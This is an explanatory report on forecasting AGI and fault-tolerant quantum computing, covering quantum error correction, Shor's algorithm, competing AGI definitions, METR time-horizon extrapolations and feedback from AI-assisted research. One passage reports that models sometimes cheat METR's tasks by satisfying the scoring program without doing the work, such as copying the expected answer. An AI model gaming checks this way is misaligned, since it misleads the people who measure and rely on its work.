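# Forecasting artificial general intelligence and fault-tolerant quantum computing, and planning while the dates are uncertain

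## The two technologies and what would count as their arrival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. A fault-tolerant quantum computer uses quantum states to compute and corrects its errors faster than they build up, so that long calculations finish correctly. Nobody has yet built a large one, and whether anybody has built AGI depends on the definition.

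AGI and fault-tolerant quantum computing have little in common as engineering, but a planner has reason to consider them together because either could force an organisation to make changes that take years. AGI would alter what employers need people for. A large quantum computer could decrypt much of the traffic that today's encryption protects, and forge the digital signatures on payments and software. Informed estimates of when each will arrive differ by decades. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, and some, perhaps more than one would expect, comes from forecasters using the same name for different events.

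The "general" in AGI distinguishes it from narrow systems, such as chess programs, that do one thing. Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers that companies first train to predict text and then train further on tasks. As agents, these models use software tools and carry out jobs that take many steps. Their abilities are broad and uneven. AGI refers to a level of performance, however a system reaches it, so an observer can't tell that one has arrived by examining its parts. A quantum computer, by contrast, is a particular kind of hardware.

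### Qubits, errors and error correction

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical object, such as an ion, an atom or a superconducting circuit, that has two states and can also hold a weighted combination of them, called a superposition. The weights are numbers called amplitudes. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, and the amplitudes determine the odds. Two qubits have four amplitudes, three have eight, and n qubits have 2ⁿ, so a general state of 100 qubits takes about 10³⁰ numbers to write down. A measurement returns only one result, so it is misleading to say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. A quantum algorithm helps only where its designer can make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, and designers know how to do this for relatively few kinds of problem.

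Physical qubits, the hardware units, often have errors. Heat, stray fields and neighbouring qubits disturb them, control pulses run slightly too long or too strong, and detectors misread them. An ordinary bit survives small disturbances because its circuit pushes the voltage back to one of two levels. A qubit's amplitudes vary continuously, so it has no such level to return to, and small errors accumulate. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, cites a calculation in which breaking one Bitcoin key takes at least 70 million logic operations on hardware that has an error in about one of every thousand operations. Without correction, there would be about 70,000 errors.

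The simplest way to protect an ordinary bit from errors is to store three copies and take a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys the superposition. Quantum error correction instead spreads the information of one protected qubit, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits, so that no single one holds it. The machine measures only comparisons among neighbouring qubits, such as whether two of them agree. These comparisons show where an error probably occurred without revealing the stored information. An ordinary computer works out the likely error, the quantum machine compensates for it, and the cycle repeats throughout the calculation.

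How much protection it has depends on the code distance, d: the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without showing up in the comparisons. A code of distance 3 corrects any single error, a code of distance 5 any two. In the surface code, the layout behind the Bitcoin calculation, one logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits, which makes 17 at distance 3 and 1,249 at distance 25. Whether the extra hardware pays off depends on a threshold. Roughly,

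p_L ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the error rate of the physical qubits, p_th the threshold, A a constant and p_L the error rate of the logical qubit. If p is a tenth of the threshold, each increase of two in the distance makes logical errors ten times rarer. If p lies above the threshold, a bigger code makes matters worse, because the added qubits bring in more errors than the code removes. A fault-tolerant machine has to stay on the right side of this line while it computes, even though its checks and corrections are themselves imperfect.

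### What Shor's algorithm breaks and what it leaves intact

Public-key cryptography gives each user two linked keys, a public one to share and a private one to keep secret. It is used for encryption, which keeps contents secret, and for digital signatures, which prove who authorised something. To encrypt a message, the sender uses the recipient's public key to protect it or, more often, to agree on a temporary key that protects it, and only the holder of the private key can read the message. To sign a document, the owner marks it with the private key, and anyone can check the mark with the public key.

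Both jobs depend on arithmetic that is easy to do and hard to reverse. To get an RSA private key, an attacker must find the two prime factors of a very large number. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is a point produced by adding a known starting point to itself k times, and the attacker must find k. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm solves both problems efficiently on a large enough error-corrected quantum computer.

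A small example shows how Shor's algorithm works. To factor 15, one picks a number such as 7, divides its successive powers by 15 and keeps the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again. The pattern repeats every four steps, and halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4. The numbers on either side of 4, which are 3 and 5, are the factors. Some starting numbers fail, and one then picks another. For a 2048-bit number, which has about 617 digits, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by any known method. Shor's algorithm puts a quantum computer into a superposition over a great many powers and computes the remainders. It then applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes largely cancel except at values that reveal the cycle's length. Simple arithmetic then gives the factors. A similar search for a repeating pattern recovers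 k from an elliptic-curve key.

Hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint, and symmetric ciphers, in which both parties hold the same secret key, have no such pattern. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, a search method that reduces the number of steps only to about its square root. It would cut a search through 2²⁵⁶ possibilities to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still infeasible. Gershteyn and Alber cite an estimate that, with error correction, attacking one standard hash would take about 2¹⁶⁶ basic machine cycles. They conclude that a quantum computer threatens the signatures that authorise Bitcoin payments but leaves Bitcoin mining, which relies on hashing, essentially safe. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) replaces the vulnerable public-key methods with others that run on ordinary computers and are based on problems that no known quantum attack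 can solve efficiently.

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), one that can break widely used public-key encryption in practical time, would threaten encrypted data and digital signatures at different times. An eavesdropper can record an organisation's encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a CRQC exists, so a secret that must last twenty years is already at risk if a CRQC is fifteen years away. A forger needs a CRQC while people still trust the signing key, so its later arrival would not in the same way undo a signature that someone checked and acted on years before.

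### How to read a forecast of a date

An honest forecast of an uncertain date spreads probability over many years, and quoting a single year from it can mislead badly. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027 and has a reputation for expecting powerful AI soon. His single likeliest year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, yet he puts only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median date, by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of his probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Most people told only "2030" would assume a much narrower range, something like 2029 to 2031.

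Cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date, is more informative and more useful for planning, because plans have dates too. Kokotajlo's curve gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. An organisation that planned only for the most likely term would be planning for a case that he thinks will probably not happen. Quantum forecasts are often already cumulative. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) reports that the 26 experts surveyed put the chance of a CRQC within ten years at 28–49%.

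A median is an even worse summary when a distribution has two peaks. Gershteyn and Alber combine expert surveys centred near 2038–2040 with a model of hardware progress centred near 2052. The combined median falls around 2046, in the less likely period between the peaks. Gershteyn and Alber advise readers to use the cumulative figures and the spread instead.

Some forecasts also depend on a condition that people tend to drop when repeating them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, if it does come before then, gave 2050 as the median year. Together, these answers imply about a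 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. The conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches the 62.5% needed for an even chance overall (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5) sometime between those years. These figures are approximate because the two medians come from separate answers, and no single panelist necessarily gave both.

### Which AGI?

When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the age of AGI might have begun, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg column. A month later, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. The sample is small, but sampling error can't explain the gap between that result and a median of 2050. Cybernews had asked about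 a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training, while LEAP's definition is much more demanding. Even people who accept "AI that can match humans at most tasks" as a definition can disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard, a problem IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* highlights.

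LEAP is strict on both points. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Because the definition covers every such occupation, a single one in which the system fell short would delay the date. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that the system exists, rather than the year it arrives.

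A footnote to the same Forecasting Research Institute article describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Compared with the two-part definition, the footnote sets a higher level of human performance to beat, is less strict about task coverage, and has no cost limit. The article's 2050 median is a forecast for the two-part definition, so quoting it with the footnote attaches it to the wrong event.

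AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, uses two milestones, and both include physical work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines "full automation of labor" as achieved when machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Requiring machines to cost less than workers is stricter than LEAP's factor of five. Both milestones can be met before any employer adopts the machines.

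Survey respondents expect the second milestone much later than the first, although occupations consist of tasks and the two should therefore arrive at nearly the same time. In the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the date for an even chance was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts has no settled explanation, but differences in how the questions are presented may contribute. The question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the question about occupations follows others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The 56-year gap between the two answers is larger than the gap between many optimists and many sceptics.

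Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, tries to avoid this problem with concrete tests. Its lower milestone is now called "weakly general AI", but an older version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, applied nearly the same tests to "artificial general intelligence". A single system had to pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human), score 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the American SAT exam, and explore all 24 rooms of an Atari game after less than 100 hours of play. Very few employers would reorganise around a system because it had passed these four tests.

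The higher milestone is the "first general AI system". The version copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, score 90% on interview-level programming problems, and score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a broad test of knowledge. A February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* keeps the 90% average but drops the 75% minimum, so the target has changed slightly while people were forecasting it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the model car makes the test too strict for anyone concerned with office work, because robotics lags. It also considers the test too lax, because nothing in it demands long stretches of independent work or new scientific ideas, and a system could pass without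 being able to do most remote jobs. Another weakness is that the question can close without a demonstration, on a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone, the automated coder, an AI that can take over the coding work of an AI company. It matters because such an AI might speed up the development of its successors. This milestone is harder to check than it sounds. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code it merged as of November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). AI can write 90% of a company's code while the company still depends on engineers to decide what to build and to catch the models' mistakes. The share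 of code written by AI measures progress toward the milestone, which arrives only when the company no longer needs those engineers for the coding work.

None of these definitions marks the point at which work changes. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AGI's arrival and the point at which AI actually does half of those jobs. Its author thinks the gap is about as likely as not to last less than ten years. An agency worried about misuse needs to know when AGI will arrive, while an employer deciding on headcount needs to know when AI will actually be doing the jobs.

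The word "AGI" still has some use. Forethought compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to climb through it, although once inside they will not agree on where it began. The comparison seems right, but it also implies that the word becomes less useful as the systems get closer, which was roughly the situation in 2026. It is better to choose a threshold by its consequences. Forethought's candidates include AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A firm can choose something more modest, such as an AI that handles its insurance claims from start to finish at an acceptable cost, and then look for the published forecast that comes closest to that.

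### Four quantum events

News about quantum computing mixes together at least four events, and only two of them threaten anybody's encryption.

A first useful machine with about 100 logical qubits would be a scientific instrument, most plausibly for problems in chemistry and materials. Gershteyn and Alber list a demonstration by Harvard, MIT and QuEra that already used up to 96 logical qubits, but the number of qubits alone does not make a machine useful. It must also perform enough operations before a logical error spoils the result, and the result must be one that an ordinary computer could not produce more cheaply. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take more than ten times as many logical qubits.

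When a company announces a "fault-tolerant" product, it chooses both the label and the date. A machine with only a handful of logical qubits can be fault-tolerant, so a buyer learns more from the number of logical qubits, their error rate per operation and the machine's speed than from the label.

The remaining two events are attacks. One is recovering a private key from a 256-bit elliptic-curve public key, the kind Bitcoin and Ethereum use. The definition of this event needs a time limit as well as a key size, because a machine's speed affects which attacks it can carry out. According to Gershteyn and Alber, a machine with fast hardware, such as superconducting circuits, might derive a key in 9 to 12 minutes, which is fast enough in some cases to steal a Bitcoin payment while it awaits confirmation. Slower hardware, such as trapped ions, could not do that, but it could still attack a key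 that has been public for years. The other event is factoring a 2048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. The two events could happen in different years, and a forecast for "a CRQC" may refer to either.

Anyone with a laptop can verify either attack, by multiplying the two claimed factors or by computing the public key from the claimed private one, and a clock can measure how long the attack took. No AGI milestone can be verified this simply. LEAP needs a vote of its panel, and Metaculus provides for a committee of three if the answer is in doubt. The precision of the quantum target makes it easier to plan around and lets engineers calculate what a machine would need. The date is still no better known, as the two peaks in Gershteyn and Alber's forecast show. The public also might not hear of the event when it happens, because a government that owned the first such machine would have strong reasons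 to keep it secret.

| Event | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|
| AGI as LEAP defines it | How many professional and office staff to hire, train and promise long careers |
| High-level machine intelligence; full automation of labor | Commitments that span a working life, such as pensions and schooling, for manual as well as office work |
| Weakly general AI | None directly; at most a reason to look again at other forecasts |
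| First general AI system | Early trials of AI in jobs that mix knowledge with handling objects |
| Automated coder | The size of software teams, and how often to review plans that assume steady AI progress |
| Useful machine with about 100 logical qubits | Whether to fund quantum trials in chemistry or materials research |
| Announced "fault-tolerant" product | Whether to buy or rent that machine |
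| Breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | When elliptic-curve signatures and key agreement must be gone, including those on cryptocurrencies |
| Factoring a 2048-bit RSA number within 24 hours | When RSA must be gone, and how long records sent under it today will stay secret |

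## Extrapolating measured AI progress

Researchers measure progress toward AGI indirectly, by testing how well models do on sets of tasks. Forecasters most often extrapolate a series from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Because the unit is hours, one chart can compare a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent paragraph with a 2026 model that writes whole programs. Planners can also extend the trend to estimate when the time horizon will reach a week or a month.

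### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The shortest tasks take about a second. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest, which is to write software that matches payments arriving from different time zones in different currencies. Experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

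The model then attempts the same tasks, six times each, with tools for running commands and editing files. Programs score the results, and METR's staff review runs that look like cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a prediction of success from the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%.

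A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

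### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | Released April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
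| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |

The first five rows come from METR's (2026) January revision, which enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps a curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat high. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published two days after the correction.

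The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting date. METR's January figures give 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old task suite and fell to 131 with the new one, which lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer models. Most later estimates of the doubling time are near four months.

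METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the chart's task suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from METR's newer evaluations. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

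### From sixteen hours to a working month

To extend the trend, one counts the doublings between today's horizon and the target and multiplies by the doubling time:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, based on a 2,000-hour working year. That is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in about 300 days, in January 2027. At four months per doubling, it would get there in spring 2027. At 207 days, close to the seven-month pace that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found for the years since 2019, it would get there in early 2028.

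The same model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would take 5.8 doublings, which at four months each means early 2028. The faster and slower rates give August 2027 and mid-2029. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique of such extrapolations, puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours instead, which would make the early 2028 date only six weeks earlier. An error in the doubling time matters more because it is multiplied by the number of doublings.

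The extrapolation relies on several assumptions, including that growth will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown in the data. That is reasonable for describing the past, but the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so the fit can't show whether growth will level off.

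The calculation also treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of only about six minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 took place in this easier range, and the 89-day rate may be too fast as a result. From half an hour upward, Fithian's relation is close to the one METR assumes, so this problem should matter less when extrapolating from 16 hours.

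METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The extrapolation assumes that success at a day of such work will extend, after enough doublings, to a month of it.

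### Why a month-long task is not AGI

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the software trend is a poor guide to when AGI in that sense will arrive.

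Even within software, the tasks are tidier than a job, since each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require care with a limited resource, and in few does a mistake have severe consequences. The people whose times set the scale also lack context, as a new freelancer would. Someone who knows the project could often finish much sooner, so a "month" on METR's scale may be a week or less of an experienced employee's work.

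The November results suggest that the tidy tasks leave out work that models do poorly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check success immediately. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because judging the choice may take months and people may still disagree about the result.

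The automated coder is the forecasting milestone closest to what METR measures. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) objected to treating METR's trend as confirmation that AGI would come within five years. It argued that METR's study contained little evidence about AGI, except some against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since sped up, which weakens the evidence against those forecasts but doesn't affect the objection to treating the trend as confirmation.

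### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model uses all the scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. The index is steadier than METR's series because it doesn't depend on a single suite of tests. When models master one benchmark, harder ones still separate them.

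On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In an analysis of four capability measures, including the ECI, Epoch found a clear acceleration around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

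The index also provides a check on the doubling time. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. That is close to the four-month rate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the rule comes from models that METR had already tested.

Progress at one company can differ from the trend at the frontier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

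Unlike a time horizon, an ECI score has no meaning outside its own scale. Nobody knows, for example, what score an AI system would need to handle an insurance claim. The index is useful for detecting whether progress has sped up or slowed down, but much less useful for predicting when AI will gain a particular ability.

### Where the tests run out

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. A suite is saturated when the best models pass nearly everything in it, and by February 2026 METR (2026) described even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks had lengths of eight hours or more for people, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those, so the other 26 lengths were estimates.

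As a result, the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, running from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a span of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. METR's David Rein has warned that these estimates are very noisy (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

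The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, because an error that affects all the models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

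Cheating also makes the time horizon hard to measure, because a model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer and copying it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the 50% horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs with cheating. The highest figure is already longer than a working month, while the lowest would reach a month in about October 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. Averaging them would be a mistake because they rest on different definitions of success, and more runs would not show which definition is right.

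The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two set-ups. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher may be closer to what a customer who uses those features would get. The higher score also left the benchmark with almost nothing more to measure, six months after its release. Changing the software doesn't always have such a large effect. When METR moved its tests to different software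 in January, most horizons changed only modestly.

### Succeeding half the time

Marcus objects to using a 50% success threshold to measure AI, and to using human working time to measure difficulty. The first objection matters in practice. A tool that succeeds half the time may save a great deal of work if someone can check the result in minutes, but it may save none if checking takes as long as doing the job.

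METR replies that a much higher threshold would be very hard to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend. If so, models will become reliable at tasks of a given length a fixed time after they first succeed at half of them. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is 2.4 doublings behind the 50% horizon, a delay of nine to ten months at the four-month doubling rate. The delay could be far longer for work that requires higher reliability. The logistic curve through the model's two horizons would put its 99% horizon at about four minutes, nearly eight doublings behind the 50% horizon, although METR has not measured that part of the curve.

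Evidence from real work supports part of this reply and casts doubt on the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so if the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time at least doubled in seven months. But Naam finds that the horizon for 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Agents seem to be improving faster at occasionally completing long tasks than at reliably completing short ones, a pattern that METR's own suite doesn't show.

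The levels differ even more than the rates. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at 9 minutes at Google. An estimate from the ECI and METR's trend would be 33 times the OpenAI figure. An insider may need only a tenth of the time that METR's outsiders take, which would explain part of the gap but leave a factor of about three. To grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working month, the horizon would have to double 9.3 times. Even if each doubling took four months, it would reach a working month in late 2029, compared with early 2028 for the benchmark's 80% horizon, and Naam argues that the horizon on real work has been growing more slowly than that.

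The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An organisation that keeps similar records of its own tasks would learn more about its exposure from them than from METR's chart.

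## What could speed up or slow down the road to AGI

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that AI companies will keep improving their models at the present rate. The rate could rise if AI takes over much of AI research. It could fall if companies run short of chips, electricity or money, or if they or their governments decide to go slower.

### How AI research could feed on itself

Models already write code, run experiments and analyse results for the people who build their successors. If this speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and can then do more of the research. Most technologies have some feedback of this kind (engineers use computers to design computers), and it rarely leads to runaway progress. Whether it does in AI depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

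Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback must be for an acceleration to be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the company added no more researchers or chips. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because some people use it for any feedback at all, and others only for AI that improves itself with no human help.

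Their loop has three links. Better AI adds to research effort, research effort produces more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI from the same amount of computing. The strength of the loop is the product of the three:

loop strength = r × e × c

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each 1% of extra effort, and c converts a proportional improvement in algorithms back into ECI points. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of e, r and c is more than 1.

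Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 and c at about 6.5, so e has to exceed 0.15, meaning that a model one ECI point better must raise research effort by more than 15%. They estimated the actual increase from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over the 16 points by which Claude models had improved since February 2025 gives about 9% per point, and a loop strength of roughly 0.6.

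Suppose a new model is one point better than expected. If the feedback has a strength of 0.6, the model's help with research eventually adds another 0.6 of a point, that gain adds 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. Feedback can therefore make progress more than twice as fast without being self-sustaining. Progress would still depend on growth in staff and chips, and would slow if that growth stopped. If the strength were above 1, each round would add more than the one before.

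The estimate of 0.6 could be too high or too low. Engineers probably overstate their gains, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return to each extra point has been rising, so the latest figure may be higher. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI grew 100-fold in six months. The two researchers who wrote the note for METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

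### Why fast AI may not mean fast research

If AI does half the work on a 100-day project ten times faster, that half takes 5 days and the other half still takes 50. The project finishes in 55 days, only 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that share goes. To make the whole project five times faster with k at 10, AI would have to do 89% of the work.

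As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Better AI may eventually take over the reviewing. Experiments are a harder bottleneck to remove because they need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Choosing experiments well can save some of that computing, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

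AI may also be much better at some parts of the research than at others, in which case progress would speed up and then stall. If the code that runs a model's calculations is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed, and further gains must come from elsewhere. Better algorithms would also be a poor substitute for more chips if they help most in very large training runs. There is evidence that they do, with efficiency improving about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and 1.5 times at small scale.

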